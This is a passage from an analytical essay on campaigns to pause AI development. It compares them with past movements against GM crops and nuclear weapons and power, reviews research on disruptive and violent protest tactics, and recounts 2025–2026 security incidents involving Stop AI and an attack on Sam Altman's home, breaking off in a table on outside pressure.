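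### Evidence that would separate them

Everyone in Parliament heard about the Hugging Face attack, but only some members had met ControlAI. A researcher could use *Hansard*, the official record of debates, to compare how often the two groups spoke about losing control of AI before and after July 2026. If incidents alone led members to speak about it, both groups should have started doing so at about the same rate. If campaigners had already made the members they briefed more receptive, those members should have reacted more strongly and been more willing to support specific laws.

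Legislators who accept a briefing are probably more interested in AI to begin with, so the comparison would have to account for that. ControlAI could solve this problem for future incidents by inviting the members it hasn't yet met in random order. The researcher would then compare everyone invited early with everyone invited late, including those who declined.

Comparing countries is a weaker test, because news of the attack reached all of them. If legislators in countries with almost no AI campaigners proposed shutdown powers just as quickly, the British campaign would look less important. But Britain also has the AI Security Institute and is home to Google DeepMind, so its politicians might have reacted early even without the campaign.

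Government drafts and internal emails could show whether officials began exploring narrower measures because of the attack, Sobel's bill or letters from voters. For state measures such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, researchers could ask legislative staff who first suggested each clause and who had clauses removed. These interviews are worth doing soon, while people still remember and before the groups involved settle on accounts that overstate their own influence.

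## What happened when people campaigned against other technologies?

AI campaigns are only a few years old, so people who want to know whether a pause is possible often look to older campaigns against technology. None of the three described here stopped a technology worldwide. In Europe, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops helped to stop new approvals about three years after the first imports. The American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze was far larger but did not achieve one, though it probably made arms talks start sooner. Opponents of nuclear power won in some countries and lost in others, and their victories may have exposed people to more air pollution from coal.

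### GM crops in Europe

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by inserting genes into plants, for example so that they survive a weedkiller. European green groups began questioning the safety of these crops in the 1980s, but few people had heard of the technology, and governments hardly regulated it until 1990.

Public opinion then turned quickly against GM crops, partly because of events that had little to do with them. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first GM crops reached Europe the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers increasingly described GM food as dangerous. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

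Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and their allies wanted shops to stop selling GM food and governments to stop farmers from growing it. They blocked ships, handed out leaflets and staged stunts, such as dressing as superheroes to take over a Monsanto office. Some activists destroyed trial fields. The protests were mostly small, and none seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people.

Campaigners against GM crops had allies in the Green parties, which joined the governments of France in 1997 and Germany in 1998. From 1997, several countries banned GM crops that the EU had already approved. Friends of the Earth also put pressure on supermarkets. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in March 1998, and the other big chains followed by the spring of 1999. The supermarkets could switch to non-GM soya with almost no loss to their customers.

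In June 1999 five EU governments said they would block all new approvals of genetically modified crops, which created a de facto moratorium. Stricter EU rules took effect in 2002 and approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers never grew the crops on a large scale. In 2018 they planted about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The genetically modified (GM) seed industry had a lot to lose. Its worldwide sales grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

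Historians disagree about how much of this the campaigners caused. The first national bans came before the supermarkets acted, so the corporate campaign reinforced a trend already under way. Mad cow disease might have turned Europeans against unfamiliar food even without Greenpeace. American regulators were stricter than European ones on several hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, which counts against the view of some writers that a European culture of caution was responsible. American campaigners faced the same companies in the 1990s and achieved much less. They had no comparable food scandal to build on, and they had to persuade a single national bureaucracy, while Europeans could start with whichever government was most sympathetic. Because the two places differed in both ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

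Scientific reviews have since found approved GM foods as safe to eat as ordinary ones, so a campaign can win even if it is wrong about the danger. Europe stopped growing GM crops, but it still imports large amounts of GM soya from the Americas to feed its farm animals. That was enough for people who wanted GM plants out of their own countryside, but a pause that moved AI development abroad would do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

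### The campaign for a nuclear freeze

In December 1979 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg urged peace groups to unite behind one demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, several groups already wanted the United States to stop alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if the freeze bound both sides. PauseAI similarly answers objections about China by asking for a treaty.

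Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then large organisations and middle America, and only then to enter electoral politics. Local supporters didn't wait, and in November 1980 they put a freeze proposal on the ballot in western Massachusetts, where it won in 59 of 62 towns. The national campaign set up its headquarters in St Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast, so that it would look mainstream.

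On 12 June 1982, protesters rallied against nuclear weapons in New York. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, while Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, says hundreds of thousands. That autumn, nine of the ten states that voted on a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons approved it. Support for the freeze averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

The freeze campaign found Congress harder to persuade. In August 1982 the House of Representatives considered a resolution for an immediate freeze, but members replaced it with a weaker text by 204 votes to 202 (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). One changed vote would have saved the original. The new text supported a freeze only after both countries had sharply cut their strategic forces to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). President Ronald Reagan, who had endorsed a similar proposal, congratulated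 the House the same day (Reagan Library, 1982).

The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but its opponents had added many exceptions. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the United States could keep modernising and deploying weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement, and could still replace old weapons one for one after that. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* adds that the resolution was non-binding, and that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions of the kind Reagan favoured followed in time. Reagan still rejected it. In October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment from Edward Kennedy by 58 votes to 40 (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

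The freeze campaign also worked through people in government. Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, had introduced the idea in the Senate, and Forsberg's institute supplied officials with analysis. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) describes two ways such groups can work with insiders, by building coalitions with members of Congress and by quietly backing officials who already want arms control.

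The White House treated the nuclear freeze campaign as a threat to its military spending and to Reagan's re-election. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, describes how Reagan's advisers used abortion and school prayer to try to separate the freeze's Christian supporters from its secular organisers. Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election. By then press coverage had declined, and the movement shrank for the rest of the decade.

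### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about how a nuclear attack on the United States affects ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, which gave anti-nuclear campaigners an opportunity that no AI campaign has had. Campaigners had obtained copies in advance and organised viewing parties, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes in the day before and after the broadcast.

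But the film hardly changed people's views on policy. Overpeck reports that a George Washington University poll found no change in support for the freeze, and that another poll found more support for Reagan's nuclear policies after the broadcast. Viewers tended to interpret the film according to what they already believed. A family that opposed disarmament saw it as propaganda, while a family that supported the freeze saw it as a shock to complacent people. Reagan's officials were also ready to respond, and Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film to say it showed why the United States needed weapons to deter an attack. Support for the freeze was also already above 70%, which left fewer people to persuade.

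Polls on policy could have missed other effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked people how much they thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it, and concluded that published polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact. In a separate survey of students, viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film, while students who hadn't seen it became somewhat more favourable toward nuclear warfare. Most similar studies didn't find this pattern. People who didn't watch still heard about the film for weeks from newspapers and friends. Comparing them with viewers can therefore miss an effect that reached the whole country, as can comparing rainy and dry counties.

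The most important viewer of *The Day After* was Reagan, who saw it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues that the film and its aftermath made the world safer than it had been for decades. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, since Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence.

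### Did the freeze campaign move Reagan?

Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In 1987 he signed one that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and historians still argue about why.

Wittner gives much of the credit to the freeze and its European counterparts. In April 1982, soon after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told protesters, "I'm with you." In the autumn of 1983 he told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The remark to Shultz is better evidence than the speeches, because Reagan made it in private and it connected policy with public pressure. Wittner adds that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met Western campaigners and adopted some of their ideas.

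Other historians credit American strength. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* recounts George Bush saying in 1992 that his side hadn't listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that its military build-up had worked. Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders deny that American power intimidated them, although they would hardly want to admit it if it had.

The political scientist Beth Fischer thinks Reagan changed his own mind. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, a review of her book, she points to a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983, and the film *The Day After*. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* sets out the rival view that Reagan stayed a hardliner and simply accepted Gorbachev's concessions.

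Reagan's language softened in April 1982, well before the airliner or the film, so neither can explain that change. But Peterson points out that Reagan already belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons in 1945, so the freeze can't have given him the idea of abolition. Peterson also thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its force before Reagan's second term, when the treaty was signed.

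Knopf's more modest claim fits the evidence best. He thinks the freeze campaign made the administration start talks earlier than it had planned and work out its own proposals faster, but had little influence on the content of any treaty. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) supports this with a statistical analysis in which protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control. However, Knopf took part in the freeze movement, and fear of war could have caused both the protests and the talks. Still, his account explains how the campaign could have an effect in 1982 without getting what it asked for.

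Starting talks also didn't guarantee an agreement. Negotiations broke down in late 1983 and didn't resume for more than a year. The 1987 treaty came seven years after Forsberg published her demand, and became possible only under a new Soviet leader.

### Nuclear power

Campaigners against nuclear power usually began by trying to stop a particular plant and later demanded an end to the whole industry. Austria had finished its first reactor by 1978, but voters rejected nuclear power by less than one percentage point in a referendum that November, and the plant never opened. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its reactors.

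The German campaign against nuclear power lasted almost fifty years. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, which the operator never built. The Green Party grew out of this movement, entered the national government in 1998 and agreed a slow phase-out with its coalition partner. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors in 2010, a decision worth an estimated €73 billion to energy companies. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, huge numbers of people protested, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and she reversed her policy within months. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices. Campaigners outside government had pressed for this for decades, but ministers in two very different governments had to write the phase-out into law.

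France also had an anti-nuclear movement in the 1970s, but its government wanted to depend less on imported oil and built more than 50 reactors. France kept them running after the Fukushima accident. Accidents therefore seem to have changed policy only where there was a strong movement and a party that could win votes from it.

People disagree about how much campaigners contributed to the decline of nuclear construction in the United States. Utilities began cancelling reactors several years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. After the accident, regulators tightened the rules, and construction nearly stopped for decades. Campaigners often claim this as a victory. Opponents raised costs further through lawsuits and demands for stricter rules, so the economic and political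 explanations overlap.

Some of these victories probably led to deaths. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mainly through air pollution, even counting Chernobyl. Germany was still burning a lot of coal when it closed working reactors, and it could have closed coal plants first. Any figure for the number of people harmed is an estimate, because it depends on which plants would otherwise have closed. But the German example is a reason to ask supporters of an AI pause what people would do instead, especially if the pause stopped only the most careful companies.

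### How AI compares

| | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | None proven, but a recent food scandal | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Break-ins by AI agents, but no mass deaths |
| Economic value | High for seed companies, low for shoppers | Low outside the arms industry | High | Very high, with many everyday users |
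| Number of producers | A few large companies | Two dominant states | A few reactor builders, many utilities | A few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Military interest | Almost none | Extreme | Some, because reactors can support a weapons programme | High |
| Ease of verification | Fairly easy, with genetic tests | Easy for missiles and large tests, harder for production | Easy for power plants | Possible for large data centres, hard for what runs inside them |
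| Time available | Decades | Unknown, since war could start at any time | Decades | Unknown, possibly a few years |
| Does stopping in one country suffice? | Mostly, for its own fields | No | Mostly, though fallout crosses borders | No |

None of these technologies closely resembles AI. Like AI, GM crops had powerful companies behind them and had not caused a disaster. But shoppers didn't miss GM soya, whereas many people use AI every day and would notice if it stopped improving. Supermarkets could also switch suppliers at little cost, while an AI company has no substitute for a better model.

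Of these technologies, nuclear weapons are the most similar to AI in military rivalry and the need for agreement between countries. That makes the nuclear freeze campaign the most discouraging case for people who want a pause on AI. The campaign had majority support, the backing of a major party and a crowd thousands of times larger than any AI march, but it failed to win a freeze. Most Americans who supported a freeze also doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it, and voters may similarly doubt that China would honour a pause.

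The table doesn't show whether each campaign needed governments to act or only to withhold permission, which may matter as much as any difference it does show. Companies needed permission to sell GM crops in Europe or to build reactors, so opponents could win by getting officials to refuse or delay. The freeze campaign had to get two governments to do something new, so delay helped its opponents. A campaign to pause AI is in the same position as the freeze, because AI companies mostly don't need permission to train a model. This is another argument for Elmore's proposal to shift the burden of proof, since a divided or hesitant government would then slow AI down instead of letting it continue. Governments would still have to act once to adopt such a rule.

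### The campaigns people forget

We can't tell from three cases which of these differences matters, because each case differs from AI in several ways at once. Two of the cases also aren't independent. Germany's Greens grew out of the anti-nuclear movement and then opposed GM crops, so the same people, skills and political party contributed to both victories. Counting them separately would make the evidence that protest works look stronger than it is.

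People remember successful campaigns better than failed ones, and few could name a group that tried to stop a technology and gave up after two years. Suppose five of 100 campaigns against new technologies succeeded, and historians wrote about all five successes but only five of the failures. A reader would conclude that half of such campaigns work, when the real figure is 5%. AI campaigners who cite the British abolitionists, for example, are choosing one of the most successful movements in history.

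Sceptics can also choose examples that support their view. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that technologies with many uses nearly always spread. The Ottoman Empire had no Turkish-language printing press until 1727, and Japan kept out most foreign technology for more than two centuries, but both eventually let the technology in. A lasting halt looks hopeless if AI is like printing and electricity, while restraint looks difficult but possible if it is more like nuclear weapons or GM crops. Neither comparison is obviously right, and even Suleyman's examples include delays of many decades, which might be enough time for safety research.

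Accounts of what the nuclear freeze campaign achieved vary with the loyalties of the people writing them. Peterson says former members dominate the writing about the campaign, while historians of Reagan tend to play down the threat it posed to him.

For a fairer test, researchers could choose campaigns before looking at their results, for example by listing every campaign against a new technology that newspapers reported between 1950 and 2000. They could then count how many succeeded and check whether licensing, substitutes or a disaster made success more likely. The list would still miss campaigns too small to make the news, but it would include far more failures than the usual examples do.

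### What this implies for a global pause

These cases show that people can sometimes stop a profitable or strategically useful technology. Europe gave up a lucrative crop, and Germany closed reactors during an energy crisis. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but had abandoned its programme by 1968, partly because of the cost and partly because the public and much of the ruling party had turned against it.

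But these were decisions by one country or one group of allies, and others remained free to go ahead. They show that public pressure can bring about a national halt, which might be a first step toward a treaty, but we can't use them to estimate how likely rival powers are to stop together. The best precedent for that is the 1987 missile treaty, which required two leaders who both wanted a deal.

These campaigns also took a long time. The GM campaign seems fast only if we count from 1996 and leave out the previous decade, when hardly anyone listened. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, campaigners need to succeed faster than any of the three did. Incidents could speed things up, as Fukushima did in Germany, but the German movement had been organising for 36 years by then.

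A pause would also be harder to define than the missile treaty. Inspectors could count the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate, and watch them being destroyed. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would have to decide what to measure, such as chips, computing power or the abilities of a finished model, and revise that choice as companies learned to build more capable models with less computing power.

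## Do disruptive or violent tactics help or hurt a cause?

Disruptive protests usually make people like the protesters less, but they attract attention and can raise support for more moderate groups with the same cause. Violence by protesters seems to do more harm, although some evidence points the other way. Activists destroyed GM crops in trial fields and occupied a German reactor site. Both campaigns later got much of what they wanted, but they might have won without those tactics.

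Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three outcomes: support for the protesters, support for their cause, and support for moderate groups that share it. A driver stuck behind climate activists sitting on a motorway may despise them, still want the government to do more about climate change, and decide that Friends of the Earth is the sensible group to support. A researcher who asked her only about the activists would conclude that the protest had backfired.

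### How people react to extreme protests

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, three of them preregistered (with plans recorded in advance), and found in all six that people supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme. Participants learned about protests by various movements, including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion groups, and the researchers varied how extreme the protests were. They counted an action as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Examples included blocking a highway and vandalising property.

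Feinberg and colleagues also found that, in five of the six experiments, people's negative reactions to extreme tactics reduced their support for the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their earlier views on the issue. This result is less certain than the first because the researchers could randomly assign which protest each person learned about, but not how people reacted to it. People who reacted badly may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their opinion of the cause.

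The last three experiments looked more closely at why support fell. People thought the extreme actions were immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the movement and were less likely to identify with it. Feinberg and colleagues call this a dilemma because earlier research found that extreme actions can also pressure institutions and raise awareness of a movement.

James Özden of Social Change Lab thinks the experiments leave out this second advantage. He points out in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the researchers made sure everyone heard about the protest, whereas in real life few people hear about a quiet one. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them, gaining 2,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches ten million and wins over only 0.1% gains 10,000. But if the blockade loses 0.1% on balance, the movement ends up with 10,000 fewer supporters. His argument works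 only if a disruptive protest wins over more of the people who hear about it than it puts off. An experiment that compares a blockade with a march can't establish this, because the blockade could do worse than the march and still be better than no protest.

Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) studied the effect of a real riot, using a survey that was already under way when violence broke out in Barcelona in 2016 over the eviction of squatters. Support for 15-M, the Spanish anti-austerity movement, was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riot than among those interviewed before it. Nobody had planned the survey around the riot, so the two groups should have been similar. People who stopped supporting the movement may still have opposed austerity.

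### When radicals help moderates

The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's radical groups have on support for its moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines first studied it systematically in the American civil rights movement, where moderate organisations received more money from outside donors as radical groups became more prominent. Haines adds in *Radical Flank Effects* that whether a group counts as radical depends on how far outsiders see its aims, language and tactics as legitimate, so a group once considered radical can later be considered moderate.

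Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested how one group's radical tactics affect support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants identified more with the moderate group and supported it more. The description of the moderate group was the same either way, but participants saw the group as less radical by comparison.

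A radical agenda on its own did not have this effect. The experiments therefore don't support the hope of some AI campaigners that demanding a worldwide halt will make more modest proposals look reasonable. They don't refute it either, because they measured support for groups, not policies.

The best evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In November 2022 its supporters spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more. In the whole sample, support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53% in two weeks.

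The study had no comparison group, because almost everyone in Britain could have heard about the protests. A United Nations climate summit took place in the same month, and news about it could have made people both more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer toward Friends of the Earth. Several of the researchers, including Özden, also worked for Social Change Lab, which hopes to help movements succeed. The result is encouraging for moderate groups, but it's weaker evidence than the experiments.

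Another pair of experiments, reported in *The Radical Flank* by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, had mixed results. Each gave people a fake newspaper article about protests. In the first, with 485 people, the protesters opposed a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, and adding a radical group to the article raised support for the moderates. In the second, with 455 people, the protests were about fracking in the United States. The radical group lost support, but the moderates didn't clearly gain any. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. Moderates therefore can't count on benefiting whenever someone in their movement does something unpopular.

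### Violence and votes in the 1960s

Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near peaceful protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. Riots broke out in more than a hundred cities after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, and Wasow used rainfall that month to estimate their effect on the November presidential election. He concluded that they probably moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points toward the Republicans. Richard Nixon, the Republican, won the national vote by less than one point, and Wasow argues that Nixon would probably have lost without the violence.

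Peaceful and violent protests both attracted attention, but to different subjects. Newspapers and members of Congress talked more about civil rights after peaceful protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, and more about crime and riots after violent ones. Publicity may not always help a cause, since a violent protest may draw attention to public order without making the original grievance better known.

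The 1968 estimate has a wide range and depends on a single month's weather, so it has the usual weaknesses of rainfall studies. The estimate for peaceful protests doesn't rely on chance weather, so it may partly reflect opinion that was already changing.

By contrast, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared local votes on school funding before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that support for spending more had risen. More Black and white residents had registered to vote, many of them as Democrats. Wasow studied white voters across the country, many of whom feared the riots and had little sympathy for the rioters. The voters in Los Angeles lived in a liberal city, and many shared the anger at the acquittal of the police officers who had beaten Rodney King. Violence may mobilise people who already sympathise with a cause and still turn enough other voters against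 it to lose a national election.

### How the findings can all be true

Willer and Feinberg worked on both sets of experiments. The first set found that people turn against a group that uses extreme tactics. The second found that some of them then view a moderate group in the same movement more favourably. These findings are compatible, because extreme tactics can hurt a movement in the first way and help it in the second at the same time.

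Whether the cause gains overall depends partly on how easily the public can tell its radical and moderate groups apart. Participants in the flank experiments read about two groups and what each one did. British people in 2022 could also tell Just Stop Oil from Friends of the Earth, which had been campaigning for more than fifty years. If people had thought of them as one group, the moderates would probably have shared the blame.

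The severity of the harm also matters. Commuters can be furious about a roadblock and still think the activists have a point, but they're much less likely to think that about someone who tries to kill a person. How well known the movement is may matter too, because an unknown cause gains more from publicity than a well-known one.

### Insulate Britain

From September 2021, Insulate Britain repeatedly blocked the M25 and other major roads. It wanted the government to pay for insulating all social housing by 2025 and to fund a plan to insulate every home by 2030. The blockades made the group very unpopular. In a YouGov poll that October, about seven in ten people opposed its actions.

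They also got people talking about insulation. The psychologist Colin Davis looked at how often British newspapers used the word "insulation", which isn't in the group's name, and found a clear increase after the blockades began. Home insulation is a dull subject that rarely makes the front page, so a peaceful march probably wouldn't have done the same.

But the group didn't get its policy, and in February 2022 it admitted that it had failed to make the government act. That November the government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme, much smaller than what the group had demanded. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up the price of gas, so ministers had a strong reason to cut heating bills even without the blockades. The blockades may have made insulation a more familiar answer to high bills, but no study has separated their effect from that of the bills themselves.

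The harms are easier to trace. Courts jailed nine members of Insulate Britain in November 2021 for breaking an injunction against its blockades, and Parliament passed laws in 2022 and 2023 that increased penalties for obstructing roads and created new protest offences. Those laws also apply to people with no connection to the group.

Just Stop Oil grew out of the same network of activists and defended its tactics similarly. A supporter quoted in The New European's *Just Stop Oil* said the media would cover the group only if they could "vilify" it. Another supporter cited research on radical flanks as a reason to accept being disliked. The group claimed victory in 2024, when the new Labour government's manifesto promised no new licences to explore for oil and gas. *Just Stop Oil Has Declared Victory. What Now?* (Hames, 2024) quotes the government's reasons. According to the manifesto, new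 licences wouldn't lower household bills or make the country's energy secure, and would make climate change worse. Just Stop Oil shared the concern about climate change, but many less disruptive groups had asked for the same policy, so the manifesto doesn't show that the blockades made the difference.

Five of the people behind the M25 protests received prison sentences of four or five years, which the Court of Appeal later reduced. Morning Star's *Campaign groups to intervene in M25 protesters' appeals* reports that Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace intervened in those appeals. A moderate group may gain supporters by looking different from the radicals but still have reason to defend the radicals in court, because harsh sentences could threaten its own members.

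### Hunger strikes and locked doors

AI campaigners have used disruptive tactics much less than climate activists have. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* counts three people in the hunger strikes of September 2025. The strikes were an escalation, but they endangered only the strikers. They hardly count as extreme by Feinberg and colleagues' definition, because they didn't harm other people or stop anyone from getting to work, so the experiments give no strong reason to expect a backlash. One person can also keep a hunger strike going for weeks, which gives reporters more time to notice it than an afternoon march does. Nobody has measured whether the strikes made the public more sympathetic or just convinced people that the strikers were odd.

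Stop AI went further by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three of its protesters for this in February 2025. Later that year, someone from the public defender's office interrupted one of Sam Altman's public appearances to hand him a subpoena for their trial. This made national news, and the arrests ended up producing more publicity than the blockade.

PauseAI does not allow any of this. It counts damage to property as violence, and its volunteers may not trespass, block streets or chain themselves to doors. Stop AI's two founders were both involved in PauseAI before they started their own group in 2024. Holly Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. A moderate group can benefit from a radical one only if the two are separate organisations with different rules and outsiders notice the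 separation.

### Two security incidents

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told the police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to kill people there. According to a Stop AI statement that Techdirt reproduces, he had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing to give him access to the group's money, and had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, and its members warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. According to City Journal, it was unclear whether he was the man described in an emergency call near one of the offices. Nobody attacked OpenAI that day. The founder was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested the allegations.

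The episode shows the limits of a nonviolence policy, since Stop AI had one from the beginning and the founder had often endorsed it in public. But the people who raised the alarm were fellow members who knew him well enough to see that something was wrong, and someone who becomes desperate alone has no colleagues to notice.

In the second incident, prosecutors say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Altman's home on 10 April 2026, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says police found him carrying a document that called for killing AI executives. His writings also warned of "impending extinction", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

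As of July 2026, no court had decided whether Moreno-Gama did what prosecutors say, or what part his beliefs or any mental illness played in the attack. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty in May to state charges including attempted murder. He also faces two federal charges. A judge ordered him held until trial, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that the court heard he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers weren't asking for that. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether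 there was enough evidence for a trial.

### How campaigners responded

Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama never had a role in the group. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after a moderator said it would.

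Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that condemning violence isn't enough. She thinks that when prominent people keep saying extinction is imminent, anxious young followers can become radicalised even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Her argument is somewhat persuasive, because someone who is certain that a company is about to kill everyone may feel that anything is justified. But many people have heard those warnings and very few have turned to violence. We can't tell how much the warnings increase the danger from the case of one defendant, who was psychotic according to his lawyer. If the warnings are true, keeping quiet about them would also be harmful.

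Campaigners can reduce the risk of violence while still warning about AI. They can avoid claiming more certainty about dates than anyone has, ban talk of violence from their forums, and give frightened people something lawful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made the last point after the attack. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns that ignoring people's concerns can make some of them more extreme. He compares AI's critics to the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them, but he thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

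*You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who campaigns to reduce AI risk, argues that attacks would also fail to achieve their aims. It predicts that they would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. Governments might also start to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. The prediction about suppression is plausible, given how Parliament responded to mere roadblocks. The one about cooperation is more speculative, but a loss of cooperation would especially hurt people whose main demand is a treaty. Trying to kill someone would be wrong even if it worked, and killing one executive wouldn't stop his company or its competitors from training the next model.

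### Did the attack change public opinion?

No published study appears to have measured the effect of the lockdown or the firebombing on public opinion. The movement didn't visibly collapse. The San Francisco march in July drew at least as many people as the one in March, and legislators in Britain continued to sign ControlAI's statement. But marchers and legislators who already know the campaigners are the people least likely to confuse them with an attacker, so their support is weak evidence of how everyone else reacted.

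Researchers may still be able to measure the attack's effect on public opinion if a polling company was partway through a survey about AI on 10 April 2026. They could compare people interviewed shortly before the attack with people interviewed shortly after, as Muñoz and Anduiza did in Barcelona. The survey would need to have included separate questions about the campaign groups, the demand for a pause and the risk of extinction, since the attack might have damaged opinion of the groups without changing views on the pause or the risk.

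The flank experiments don't establish that the attack helped PauseAI by making it look moderate. Participants in those experiments learned which group had used radical tactics. After the firebombing, many people first heard of PauseAI in news reports about a suspect who had posted on its server. PauseAI and Stop AI also have similar names, unlike Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil. Elmore had to interrupt preparations for a peaceful demonstration in Washington to explain that her group had nothing to do with the attack.

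## Does outside pressure help or hurt work on the inside?

Outside pressure can help insiders win a safety measure, but only if the company expects the pressure to ease once it agrees. Pressure can also take away insiders' access, turn AI into a partisan issue and give opponents a reason to organise. A simple bargaining example with invented figures illustrates when pressure helps.

Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI company $50 million, and refusing it would cost $20 million in bad publicity and lost staff. The company refuses because that is $30 million cheaper. Campaigners can change this decision by making refusal more expensive, and insiders can do so by finding a cheaper way to get the same safety benefit.

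| Situation | Cost of agreeing | Cost of refusing | Result |
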